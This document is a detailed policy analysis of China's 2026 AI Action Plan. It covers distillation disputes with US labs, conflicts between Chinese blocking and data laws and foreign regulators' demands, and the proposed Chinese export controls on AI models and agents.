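Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, and found that distillation had moved from Chinese universities into ordinary industrial use. In a 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model to create 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. Alibaba's researchers described using OpenAI models in 2025 to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. These papers are good evidence that the practice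 is widespread and that some researchers saw no need to hide it. They are much weaker evidence for the accusation against Moonshot, and 10,750 examples is few for an industrial operation.

A US official called distillation the main reason that Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' work described it as one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Distillation could also weaken US restrictions on chip sales, so Washington has a motive to object to it even if a lab complies with the law and no court finds a breach.

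American developers who build on Kimi or Qwen also benefit from a competitor's work, but the models' licences generally permit this. A Chinese lab that distils Claude without permission has no equivalent defence, even if distillation is a common technique.

Complying with European law could even make the dispute worse. In the synthetic-data part of the EU's training summary, which covers distillation, a lab must name the commercially available models it used. A lab that had trained on Claude's answers would have to say so publicly, and Anthropic could then use the summary as evidence that the lab had broken Anthropic's terms.

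Chinese compliance guidance could tell labs to respect these terms, and the broad definition in the 2018 guidelines would allow that. But government documents in the Reuters review encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for Chinese industry, though they don't tell companies to use American models. Officials who advised labs to follow OpenAI's terms would limit a technique that other parts of the government promote.

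## What happens when foreign law and Chinese law conflict?

A Chinese AI lab can follow most foreign consumer, safety and AI rules without breaking Chinese law. The laws can conflict when a foreign authority demands data stored in China or expects the lab to apply sanctions against other Chinese companies. Chinese law can forbid both, so the lab may have to choose which government to disobey.

### Does the plan settle the question?

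Neither official account of the Action Plan addresses conflicts between foreign and Chinese law. In the Q&A carried by Xinhua, the Commission's office only names the two overseas measures. CCTV News adds only the promise of compliance guidance and the condition about guarding against risks. In any case, the plan couldn't put foreign law first, because a Party commission's plan cannot suspend a statute.

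The Ministry of Justice gave a better indication of Beijing's position two days before the plan came out. According to *State Council Decree 835*, an analysis by the international law firm CMS, the ministry announced on 19 August that the EU had overstepped its powers in an investigation of JD.com, a large Chinese online retailer. The ministry also forbade anyone to carry out the measures concerned or help with them. JD.com runs an internet platform, so it is almost certainly a cyberspace enterprise. Beijing therefore restricted compliance with EU measures in a case about one of these companies in the same week that it promised to help them comply with overseas laws.

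### The Chinese rules that can forbid compliance

| Rule | What it forbids | Who can permit it | Main penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Security Law, Article 36 | Giving data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement agency | The "competent authorities" | 100,000 to 1 million yuan; 1 to 5 million and possible loss of the business licence if the consequences are serious |
| Personal Information Protection Law, Article 41 | The same, for personal information | The "competent authorities" | Up to 1 million yuan for refusing to correct the breach; up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover in serious cases |
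| 2021 blocking rules, Article 7 | Obeying a foreign law or measure named in a blocking order | Commerce Ministry | Warning, order to correct, fine; lawsuits |
| Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, Article 12 | Carrying out discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens or organisations | No procedure in the article | Lawsuits for damages |
| Decree 835, Articles 6 and 13 | Carrying out foreign measures that the Ministry of Justice has declared improper | Ministry of Justice | Lawsuits; fines and business restrictions for breaching a prohibition order |

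The two data laws matter most to an AI lab because they apply without any prior announcement. Both took effect in 2021 and cover data stored in China, including a German user's conversations on a server in Hangzhou. Neither law defines "law enforcement agency" or names the competent authority. The Chinese term for such an agency (执法机构) ordinarily includes regulators that can investigate and fine. The Ministry of Justice handles requests from foreign civil courts, but a lab that receives a request from a privacy regulator would probably start with the CAC.

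The blocking rules are narrower and apply when a foreign country improperly stops Chinese companies from trading with a third country. CTILS's *China Upgrades Countermeasure Toolbox* (2026) explains the procedure. A Chinese company that runs into such a restriction has 30 days to report it to the Commerce Ministry, which can then issue a blocking order. A company can apply for an exemption, and the ministry has 30 days to decide. Anyone who obeys the foreign measure without an exemption may have to compensate the Chinese companies it harms.

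China issued its first blocking order on 2 May 2026, covering US sanctions on five Chinese oil refiners accused of dealing in Iranian oil. A Chinese cloud company that closed a refiner's account to comply with those sanctions would be breaking Chinese law, but if it kept the account open, it could face US sanctions itself.

The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law has no third-country condition. Its Article 3 covers discriminatory restrictions that a foreign state places on Chinese citizens or organisations to contain China or interfere in its internal affairs. Chinese companies can sue over such measures, and Morrison Foerster's *2026年中国反制裁制度最新进展* (2026) reports that several courts have accepted their claims against foreign companies this year.

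The State Council added implementing rules in March 2025, mainly about Beijing's countermeasures. A company that ignores those countermeasures can lose access to government contracts, foreign trade and cross-border data transfers, according to CISTEC, a Japanese centre that studies trade controls. Officials can also restrict people from entering or leaving China. For a lab with users abroad, a ban on moving data across the border could do more damage than a fine.

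### Decrees 834 and 835

The State Council issued two further regulations in April 2026. One of them, Decree 834 on supply chain security, allows officials to investigate and respond to foreign measures that disrupt Chinese supplies. It also tightens control over foreign organisations that collect information about Chinese supply chains, so it might apply to a European customer that sent auditors to check where a lab's chips came from. It is much less relevant to a privacy regulator's request for user logs.

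Decree 835 is aimed directly at foreign legal demands. Under Article 6, the Ministry of Justice leads other departments in deciding whether a foreign measure amounts to "improper extraterritorial jurisdiction" (不当域外管辖). The text in Xinhua's *Regulations of the People's Republic of China on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial* (2026) tells them to consider:

- whether the measure violates international law and the basic norms of international relations;
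- whether the foreign country has an appropriate connection with the conduct;
- whether the measure endangers China's sovereignty, security or development interests, or harms its citizens and organisations;
- any other factor that officials should take into account.

The last factor leaves the test open-ended. CMS warns that companies will find it hard to predict which foreign requests will fail it.

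Once the ministry announces a finding, nobody may carry out the foreign measure or help to do so. Han Kun's lawyers read the decree as covering organisations both inside and outside China. The ministry can also issue a prohibition order to particular companies or people under Article 13. Anyone who breaches it faces the administrative penalties in Article 17, which resemble the 2025 penalties but add fines. A company that ignored only a general announcement could be sued under Article 14, but Article 17 does not seem to apply until officials issue an order or take countermeasures. CMS knew of no prohibition order when it wrote about the JD.com case.

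China can also put foreign organisations that take part in an improper measure on a new "malicious entity list". Officials can then freeze their assets in China or ban Chinese companies from doing business with them. A European law firm or data-storage company that a lab had hired to help with a regulator's request might fear being put on this list.

Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) finds no entirely new legal concepts in the two decrees and sees them as organising and extending tools built since 2020. But Decree 835 has a higher legal rank than the blocking rules and isn't limited to trade with third countries. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by China's state broadcaster, gave the example of a foreign court that bypasses treaties and makes a Chinese company hand over sensitive data held in China, a case close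 to an AI lab's concerns.

### The Nuctech case

The ministry first used Decree 835 in a case about emails. Nuctech, a Chinese company that makes security scanners, has subsidiaries in the EU. The European Commission is investigating whether the company received foreign subsidies that distort competition. China Daily (2026) dates the case to April 2024. According to Mei (2026), in *China's Countering Improper Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulation Blocked EU's Extraterritorial Data Acquisition*, officials wanted emails belonging to employees of the European subsidiaries. The emails are stored on the parent company's servers in China.

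In May 2026 the Ministry of Justice declared the EU's cross-border demands improper and barred anyone from assisting with them. The Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) complained that the EU had sought large amounts of unrelated information from inside China and had forced Chinese banks to cooperate, but it didn't specify which documents were unrelated.

The EU holds that a company cannot avoid an investigation by choosing to keep its emails abroad. If it could, any company under suspicion would have a reason to move its servers overseas. Beijing replies that the EU has no right to extend its investigation into China by pressuring a subsidiary. The United States had a similar dispute when Microsoft refused to hand over emails stored in Ireland. An appeals court sided with Microsoft in 2016, but in 2018 Congress required companies to hand over requested data under their control, wherever they store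 it.

European courts are unlikely to side with Nuctech. In August 2024 the president of the EU's General Court refused to suspend the Commission's demands. Mei notes that a company doing business in the EU cannot, in principle, use another country's law as an excuse for breaking EU rules. The EU can fine a company for withholding information in a subsidy investigation and draw unfavourable conclusions from its refusal. But if the subsidiaries comply, they risk lawsuits in China. Mei considers enforcement there largely symbolic against a European company with no Chinese assets, but this gives the group little protection because Nuctech's parent has plenty of assets in China.

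CMS reads the JD.com announcement in August as restricting the flow of information from China, not as denying the EU's right to review the case. But the ministry again did not specify which requests were excessive, so suppliers and customers who receive questions from the EU have to work this out themselves.

### A European order for DeepSeek's records

No European regulator is publicly known to have triggered Decree 835 with a demand to an AI lab. DeepSeek is a realistic example because it has stored European users' data in China. Suppose Berlin's data protection commissioner ordered DeepSeek to produce the conversation logs of 1,000 German users, and the EU's AI Office asked the company for records of how it selected its training data.

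1. DeepSeek would have to answer both under European law, which does not exempt records kept in China.

2. Its lawyers would then check Chinese law. The logs contain personal information, so DeepSeek would need approval under both data laws. It would need approval under the Data Security Law for the training records, even if they identified nobody.

3. The lawyers would also check the ordinary rules on sending data abroad. The State Council's network data regulation requires a CAC security assessment for "important data" generated in China, meaning data that could directly endanger national security, the economy or public safety if it leaked. Some training records might qualify. The logs are easier because a 2024 CAC rule waives the usual procedures for personal data that a company collected abroad and is sending back out, provided it has not mixed in Chinese personal or important data. The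 waiver doesn't remove the need for approval to give the logs to a foreign authority.

4. DeepSeek would apply for approval and ask the Europeans for more time. Neither data law sets a deadline for the Chinese decision. If the Ministry of Justice had also declared the European demand improper, DeepSeek would need its consent under Decree 835, explaining why it had to comply and how much it wanted to disclose. CMS found no public precedent for such an application.

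5. Meanwhile, DeepSeek could offer less sensitive evidence, such as statistics about the logs or a summary of the training records. The AI Office could test the model through its API, which might answer some questions without any Chinese documents. Letting European officials view files on a Chinese server would not avoid the problem, because the CAC treats remote access from abroad as a data export.

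The same regulation permits transfers of personal information that are necessary to fulfil a legal duty, but it doesn't specify whether a duty under foreign law counts. A lab would be unwise to assume it does without asking the CAC.

DeepSeek could also ask Beijing to block the demand, since Article 6 of Decree 835 lets companies propose that the Ministry of Justice examine a foreign measure. A company with something to hide would be tempted to do this, but the request would make it harder for DeepSeek to persuade a European judge that it had tried its best to cooperate.

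The financial risks can be compared for a lab with a turnover of €800 million.

| Choice | Highest fine in Europe | Highest fine in China |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over logs without approval | None for withholding them | €40 million, if officials apply the 5% limit to all turnover |
| Refuse to hand over logs | €32 million | None |
| Hand over non-personal training records without approval | None for withholding them | 5 million yuan (about $700,000) |
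| Refuse to hand over training records | €24 million | None |

These are legal maximums, and the actual fines would probably be much lower. On these figures, the lab risks a larger fine from China over the logs and from Europe over the training records. Chinese officials can also revoke a company's licence and fine its managers personally, and a lab based in Hangzhou can't leave China as easily as it can leave Germany. European regulators can also order the lab to stop processing Europeans' data.

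### Would local storage or a subsidiary help?

Keeping European logs on European servers is the best protection, because in this situation both Chinese data laws apply only to data stored in China. A lab could then answer Berlin's order without asking Beijing for permission. The lab would also have to keep copies out of China, so its engineers there could not simply download conversations for their work. Decree 835 could still apply to a demand for data held in Europe, but Beijing's two announcements so far have concerned information inside China.

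A foreign subsidiary helps much less by itself. Nuctech already had companies in the EU, and they couldn't produce emails from Chinese servers without cooperation from China. A subsidiary can even make the parent's position worse, because it gives the EU a local company to question and fine. The exemption procedure in Article 6 of Decree 835 is for "Chinese citizens and organisations", so a company registered in Dublin may not qualify, and its parent would probably have to apply instead.

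A subsidiary is more useful if it has its own servers and staff and the parent in China cannot read its data. But Beijing might not accept the separation. In a May 2026 newsletter, Dongguan's trade promotion council warned exporters that moving a company's registration abroad does not end Chinese control over technology, data and staff that came from China.

Training records are harder to relocate because most of them originate in China. The AI Act partly solves this by requiring a foreign lab's authorised representative to keep a copy of the technical documentation in case European regulators ask for it. A lab that has cleared the documents under Chinese rules can send them to the representative before any investigation begins, and the AI Office could then get them in Europe. The office might also want internal emails or the training data itself, which would probably still be in China.

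### Can Beijing demand foreign users' data?

Foreign regulators have the reverse worry, that Chinese authorities will demand data about people in other countries. They often cite China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. Under Article 7, every organisation and citizen "shall support, assist and cooperate with" (应当…支持、协助和配合) state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and must keep any intelligence secrets they learn. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to request this help. People who obstruct the agencies' work can be detained for up to 15 days.

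The law's defenders point to Article 8, which requires intelligence work to follow the law, respect human rights and protect the lawful rights of individuals and organisations. In 2018, lawyers from the Chinese firm Zhong Lun told the US communications regulator, on behalf of Huawei, that Chinese law didn't let the government order the company to plant backdoors in its equipment. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that the wording mattered less than whether a Chinese company could realistically refuse. His objection is hard to answer. Article 27 lets people report abuses by the intelligence agencies, but complaining to other officials is a weak substitute for going to an independent court.

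Other Chinese laws are more specific. Article 35 of the Data Security Law requires organisations to cooperate when police or state security agencies collect data for national security or a criminal investigation. A company that refuses can be fined 50,000 to 500,000 yuan. The agencies must follow strict approval procedures, though the law doesn't require a judge to take part.

The police inspection rules in force since October 2026 add to the worry. *China Expands Public Security Inspection Powers Across Corporate Networks* reports that checks on foreign-facing software can cover international user logs, and that companies must be able to assist the police. Inspecting how a company protects its logs differs from demanding everyone's conversations, and the State Council's network data regulation bars officials from using what they obtain in a data-security inspection for other purposes. But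 foreign regulators still have reason to ask what the police may copy and whether the company could tell its users.

European and American authorities read these laws broadly in their cases against DeepSeek and TikTok. Berlin's commissioner objected that the Chinese authorities had extensive rights to data held by Chinese companies, and the US Supreme Court cited the duty to assist intelligence work.

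TikTok denies that Beijing has asked it for European data, and no strong public evidence contradicts this. But the denial is hard to confirm, because the secrecy duty in Article 7 might prevent a company from admitting that it had received a request.

### Beijing's promise not to ask

Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi responded to these concerns on 8 September 2020, when he launched the Global Data Security Initiative a month after the Trump administration issued orders against TikTok and WeChat. He said Beijing had not asked Chinese companies to give it overseas data in breach of other countries' laws, and would not do so. The Foreign Ministry has repeated this in later disputes, including those over TikTok and DeepSeek.

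The initiative asks governments to:

- encourage companies to obey the laws of the countries where they operate;
- refrain from making their companies bring data generated abroad back home;
- respect other countries' authority over data, and not obtain data located there through companies without permission;
- use judicial assistance or other agreements when they need overseas data to investigate crimes.

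These principles fit Beijing's complaint in the Nuctech case, since Beijing wants the EU to use official channels to obtain data from China. They would also protect a French user whose conversations stay on a server in France, if Beijing kept its word. But the arrangement is voluntary, and Beijing hasn't turned Wang's promise into a law that a foreign user could enforce against Chinese intelligence agencies.

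The promise is also weaker for data that a company has already moved to China. Wang referred to "overseas data" (境外数据), and the initiative protects data "located in" other countries. Beijing could argue that a German user's conversations on a server in Hangzhou fit neither description. Storing the data in Europe would therefore help too, although the parent company would still have power over its subsidiary.

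Europe has a similar rule in Article 48 of the GDPR, which does not recognise a foreign authority's order for personal data merely because that country's law requires it. The order normally needs to be based on an international agreement, or the company must find another legal basis for the transfer. If Chinese police ordered DeepSeek to hand over European users' conversations, the lab could break European law by obeying and Chinese law by refusing. CTILS names the EU's blocking statute against certain American sanctions as one of the models for China's blocking rules.

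### Which foreign laws can a company follow in full?

| Foreign requirement | Can a Chinese company usually comply? |
|---|---|
| Product safety, advertising and consumer rights | Yes |
| AI labels, copyright policies and public training summaries | Yes, though a summary may need checking for restricted information |
| Users' rights to see or delete their data | Yes |
| Protection from access by the Chinese state | Difficult while staff or servers in China can reach the data |
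| Documents for a regulator or court | Only with approval if the documents are in China |
| Sanctions against Chinese companies | Often not without risking a lawsuit or penalty in China |

Most of the first three rows concern how a company treats people in the host country, so Beijing has little reason to interfere. China's rules for public generative AI services, in force since 2023, apply to services offered to people in mainland China. A lab can therefore run a European chatbot under European rules while keeping a separate Chinese service. If a user in Paris asks for a copy of her conversations, the lab can send them without special approval because the request doesn't come from a foreign court or law enforcement agency.

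Dongguan's trade promotion council makes a similar distinction in its discussion of Decree 835. It argues that ordinary rules on which goods may enter the American market are not an obvious target of the decree, and that Beijing would struggle to call a foreign measure improper when a Chinese company chose to enter that market and acted there. But Nuctech had also entered the European market. A foreign country can have the right to regulate a company's sales and still provoke Beijing by demanding the company's files.

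Sanctions create the clearest conflict, because the foreign government wants one Chinese company to stop dealing with another. The Dongguan newsletter describes American secondary sanctions, which threaten outsiders who trade with a sanctioned country or company, as the most typical target of Decree 835. It also lists US export controls that cover products made elsewhere with American technology. A Chinese cloud company can't fully comply with both governments if Washington tells it to drop a customer and Beijing orders it not to obey. It may be able to end the relationship for a genuine commercial reason, such as unpaid bills, since, on the newsletter's reading, the decree doesn't automatically cover ordinary business caution. A letter to the customer that gives American sanctions as the reason would be much harder to defend in a Chinese court.

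## How does the plan fit with Beijing's limits on sending AI abroad?

The Action Plan is mostly compatible with the export controls that China proposed eight weeks later. Under the proposal, Chinese labs could keep selling online access to their models but would need a licence to hand over certain advanced technology. The two policies conflict when a foreign customer or government wants a Chinese model on servers the Chinese company doesn't run, because Beijing could treat this as an export and refuse to allow it.

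### From Manus to the October proposal

| Date (2026) | Event | Who acted | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 April | Ban on the foreign purchase of Manus | Office for security reviews of foreign investment | Order to undo the deal |
| July | Reuters report of talks on limiting foreign access to top models | Chinese authorities, with large technology companies | The October proposal left online access alone |
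| 21 August | Action Plan | Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission | Issued |
| 16 October | Proposed controls on 23 AI technologies | Commerce and Science ministries | Draft; comments closed on 15 November |
| 16 October | Duty to register exports of the listed technologies | The same ministries | In force |
| 22 October | Report that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered | Yuyuan Tantian | Both had completed registration |

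Manus, which makes AI agents, began in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Meta announced at the end of that year that it would buy the company. Moving a company abroad doesn't end Chinese control over what it developed in China. According to an article in the newsletter of Dongguan's trade promotion council, officials also ask whether a foreign buyer would end up with important Chinese assets. A buyer with less than half the shares can still count as having control if it strongly influences the board, staff, finances or technology.

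The office blocked a change of ownership, so the case is weak evidence of how Beijing treats a lab that stays Chinese and sells abroad. But *Standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, an analysis of a policy document issued about two weeks after the ban, took the case as a sign that Beijing now considers agents strategically sensitive. The October list did include high-performance agents.

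In July, Chinese authorities were considering a broader limit. They had talked to companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The OECD's *China Considers Tighter Export Controls on AI and Semiconductor Technologies* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, adds that the Commerce Ministry led the effort, which also covered chip technology and important training data.

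These talks were probably part of the work on the October proposal. Officials began preparing it in the first half of the year, according to Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026). Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei, lawyers at the firm Dacheng who took part in the discussions, told Yuyuan Tantian that officials kept revising the AI entries as the industry developed. They said the published version reflected many of the companies' concerns.

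Announcement No. 48, from the Commerce Ministry (商务部, 2026) and the Science Ministry, lists 40 technologies: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biotechnology. The list was still a draft when the consultation closed, and the announcement gives no date for a final version.

The registration duty is the only part known to be in force. Before exporting a listed technology, a company has to enter its own details on the Commerce Ministry's website, along with the recipient, the country, the technology's use and the expected price. The duty applies when a company:

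- transfers ownership of the technology abroad;
- licenses technology in China for use abroad;
- passes ownership or control of technology in China to a foreign party;
- exports in any other way that the ministry specifies.

The third situation could cover a sale like Manus's, if the technology was still in China.

Late on 22 October, Yicai's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026) reported the registrations by DeepSeek and MiniMax. MiniMax, a Shanghai lab, registered some recent models and some it had not yet released, according to Cailian Press's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026). Its registration covers both open release and licensing abroad.

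The headline of Stan (2026), *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, overstates what happened, because the controls were still a draft and the announcement requires companies to submit information but describes no approval step. Exporters need to register only listed technologies, and each decides for itself whether it has any, so DeepSeek and MiniMax either thought that some of their technology was on the draft list or registered to be safe.

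### How the proposed controls would work

China has kept a catalogue of controlled technologies since 2001. When it last revised the catalogue, in July 2025, the Commerce Ministry said companies may freely export anything outside it but must register the contract. AI had already been in the catalogue for several years. Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China* lists two older entries, for AI interactive interfaces and personalised recommendations based on data analysis.

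Under the October proposal, a lab would have to answer four questions.

1. Does restricted technology move from China to another country? The Commerce Ministry calls this the core of the test. If nothing moves, the lab needs no technology export licence.
2. Is the technology on the list? Anything already public through an open-source release or an academic paper is outside the controls.
3. Is the technology banned or restricted? Nobody may export a banned technology, while a restricted one needs a licence.
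4. Does the export qualify for an automatic licence? If so, the lab can export almost as soon as it files the papers (即报即出).

The Chinese exporter, not the foreign customer, applies for the licence. The catalogue doesn't explain how officials review an application, as CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) points out, but a separate regulation does. The Commerce Ministry has 30 working days to decide, in consultation with the Science Ministry. If it approves the application, the exporter receives a letter of intent and may begin serious negotiations with the customer. The exporter then submits the signed contract, and the ministry has another 15 working days to grant or refuse the licence. An ordinary licence could take nine weeks, not counting the negotiations.

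The draft would ban exports of some kinds of AI technology and restrict exports of others. Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) identifies the models and agents whose export the ministries want to ban.

| Field | Proposed ban | Proposed licence requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Models trained on China's "core data" and then offered as a service | Models trained on "important data" and then offered as a service |
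| Agents | High-performance agents mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Other agents above a set level of performance |
| Hacking | AI that writes and mutates malicious code | AI that helps find software vulnerabilities |

"Core data" is the most sensitive category in Chinese data law, above "important data", and covers matters such as national security and the foundations of the economy. Officials would apply the rules on training data to models of any size. The draft also covers chip design and the fast connections between chips in large computing clusters.

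Elsewhere the ministries use measurable thresholds. Yuyuan Tantian mentions more than 10²⁶ operations in training, more than 2 trillion parameters, and abilities among the world's top ten. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, but its training took about 9 × 10²⁴ operations by the rough estimate above, less than a tenth of the compute threshold. The model would need a licence if passing one threshold is enough, but probably not if it has to pass all of them.

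The "top ten" test is unusual because a competitor's new model could change whether a lab is subject to the controls. Yuyuan Tantian doesn't specify whose ranking counts.

### Four ways to offer a model abroad

The Commerce Ministry says most AI technologies would remain free to export, so the table applies only if the model is on the restricted list.

| Route | Does the technology leave China? | Treatment under the proposal |
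|---|---|---|
| API on servers in China | No | Outside the controls |
| Phone app that connects to servers in China | No | Outside the controls |
| Downloadable weights | Yes, on release | Automatic licence; outside the controls once public |
| Installation in a foreign data centre | Yes | Automatic licence on the company's own cloud; otherwise an ordinary licence |

A company in São Paulo that uses DeepSeek's API never receives the weights, so it can't alter the model or keep it running if DeepSeek closes the account. The same is true of anyone using the chatbot through an app or website. Exempting this kind of access leaves a gap, because a foreign competitor could collect the answers and use them to distil the model, as Washington accuses Chinese labs of doing to American models.

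The ministry also exempts lightweight models that run on a user's own device. The test of whether technology leaves China doesn't explain this exemption, since a copy of the model does leave. Officials may think a model small enough for a phone reveals little worth protecting.

Publishing weights is the most complete transfer of the four, but the ministries propose licensing open-source releases automatically because they want to support an open-source community. In July, Yuyuan Tantian put total downloads of Chinese open models at more than 10 billion and argued that wide use helps developers find and fix faults. It also quoted a policy specialist who wants limits on releasing some frontier abilities, and access controls and safety tests for high-risk ones. Officials could still stop some releases under the list of banned technologies. For example, a lab could not publish a model trained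 on core data, because the automatic licences would cover restricted technologies, not banned ones.

Installing a model in a foreign data centre is the most complicated case. If Alibaba put a restricted model in its own data centre in Germany, it could use an automatic licence, because the ministry considers the risk on a company's own cloud fairly easy to control. Alibaba could then sell API access from Germany without a licence for each customer. If it installed the model on a German bank's servers instead, it would need an ordinary licence. But the bank could download an open-weight model without asking Beijing, because that technology is already public. The ordinary licence therefore matters most for closed models and for unpublished versions that a lab has adapted for one customer.

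### Where the two policies support each other

The October proposal gives practical meaning to the plan's phrases about "orderly" expansion and "guarding against risks". Companies may sell widely, but they must keep certain technology in China or ask before sending it abroad. The Commerce Ministry also said it still supports lawful business and technical cooperation abroad.

Several exemptions suit the industries that the Commission wants to send abroad. Chinese companies that build and run their own computing centres abroad would get automatic licences, which would help cloud providers. Automatic licences would also go to companies that send chip designs to foreign factories for manufacture, conduct joint research with foreign resources or take part in setting international standards. The controls do not cover products made with a listed technology, so a company could sell finished equipment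 abroad while keeping the design in China.

Clearer rules could also help smaller companies. The founder of an AI start-up told Cailian Press that companies like his used to have to guess where the limits were and often held back abroad. An analyst at a large brokerage said the compliance risk of Chinese models had made foreign customers hesitate, and that the registrations should increase their trust. Both spoke anonymously and have an interest in sounding optimistic. The two companies known to have registered by then were large, so their experience is weak evidence that a start-up would find the process easy.

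Dacheng's lawyers said companies now want more detailed instructions on applying the rules. The Commission could work with the Commerce Ministry to include these in the compliance guidance it has promised. Beijing would find it much easier to write a guide to a few dozen entries in a Chinese catalogue than a guide to the laws of every foreign market.

### Where they pull apart

Local hosting causes the most direct conflict. An article in the Dongguan newsletter describes a general attitude in Europe that Chinese companies can offer AI applications and cloud services if they keep data in Europe, register a local business and keep transparent accounts. EU law doesn't require every AI service to store its data in Europe, but hospitals, banks and public bodies often want this, and TikTok's Irish case showed how hard it is to justify access to European data from China.

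Suppose a hospital in Munich wants to use a closed Chinese model, on the restricted list, to summarise patient records. It has three options.

- It could use the lab's API in China. Beijing would require no technology licence, but the hospital would be sending patient records to China.
- It could use the lab's own cloud in Germany. The lab could get an automatic licence, but a Chinese company would still run the servers, and its engineers might be able to see the records.
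- It could run the model on its own servers without access from China. This protects patients best, but the lab would need an ordinary licence and Beijing could refuse.

Beijing's controls would therefore make the arrangement a German regulator would like best the hardest to obtain. The lab could solve the problem by publishing the model's weights, but the hospital might then no longer need to pay the lab. The controls could make it very difficult for a company that earns its money from closed models to serve some of the most careful foreign customers.

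Updates could add to the difficulty. Under the registration rules, a company may use one form for several technologies sent to the same recipient at the same time, but should generally file other exports separately. A lab that delivered an improved model six months later might have to register again. Under the final rules, the new version might also need a licence that the old one didn't, for example if it had entered the world's top ten. The hospital would have to consider this before signing a five-year contract.

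Foreign takeovers are another source of tension. The Action Plan offers start-ups help with stock market listings, but their investors also make money when a larger company buys the business. The Manus ban makes a sale to an American buyer look risky, even for a start-up that has moved to Singapore. Founders may respond by leaving China earlier, before they have developed anything Beijing could claim, and China would then lose the kind of company the Action Plan is meant to cultivate.

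### Supervised expansion, rival ministries or bargaining?

Yuyuan Tantian presents the October proposal as part of a coherent policy, in which China sets clear limits and lets companies expand within them. In Stan's translation, the account promised that "AI companies can continue with their commercialization efforts as usual". It also notes that the ministry described the exemptions in more detail than the restrictions. ChinaTechNews carried a similar interpretation, that Beijing wants to control how its models spread without stopping them. Reassurance from a state-run account isn't independent evidence, but the exemptions appear in the ministry's own explanations and protect the main ways Chinese labs sell abroad.

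The order of events fits this reading less well. In July, officials discussed limits on foreign access to the best models, which they would hardly have needed to do if they had settled on supervised expansion from the start. They seem to have considered a stricter policy and narrowed it after hearing from the companies. The policy may be coherent now, but it was probably still taking shape when the Commission issued the Action Plan in August.

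Rival aims among ministries could explain the same events, but there is little direct evidence of a dispute. The Commission wants technology companies to expand abroad, the Commerce Ministry has to stop sensitive technology from leaving, and a third body blocked the Manus deal. Neither the ministries' October announcement nor the Commerce Ministry's answers to journalists mention the Action Plan. However, no official or analyst quoted in the reports on the proposal describes a dispute, and the Commerce Ministry said it had assessed the list together with the ministries responsible for the industries. Different bodies can also issue separate documents because they have different powers.

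Reuters, in AsiaOne's report, describes the proposal as Beijing's latest step to limit transfers of tools that matter in its rivalry with Washington. Beijing also changed the catalogue at a useful moment in August 2020, when it added the entry on personalised recommendations while Donald Trump was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok. That gave Beijing a say over the sale of the app's algorithm. The 2026 proposal also came at a tense time. According to Yuyuan Tantian, American media had reported in July that Washington was considering a ban on Chinese open models. The distillation accusations followed in September.

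There is less evidence that Beijing is offering to trade the controls for something. The Manus ban came 17 days before Xi and Trump met on 14 May, but the economic results the Commerce Ministry announced two days later covered tariffs, farm goods, aircraft and two new councils for trade and investment, with no mention of Manus or AI. In September the two governments set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents involving advanced AI, but no known agreement links either to the export list.

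The Commerce Ministry says the revision is routine and targets no country. Security is also a plausible motive, since Reuters reports that the hacking abilities of models such as Anthropic's Mythos have worried Beijing, and the proposed ban on AI that writes malicious code fits that concern. But the ministry's policy isn't entirely neutral between countries, because it offers extra help with exports for joint projects among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025. Yuyuan Tantian criticises Washington for using AI export controls to sort countries into camps, and this extra help would let Beijing do the same in a milder way.

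The October proposal is best described as supervised expansion, mainly because a government that wanted to keep its AI at home would not give automatic licences to open-source releases. Beijing could still use the controls in negotiations later. The Commerce Ministry has promised to keep adjusting the list as technology develops, and it could also add or remove entries when relations with Washington change.
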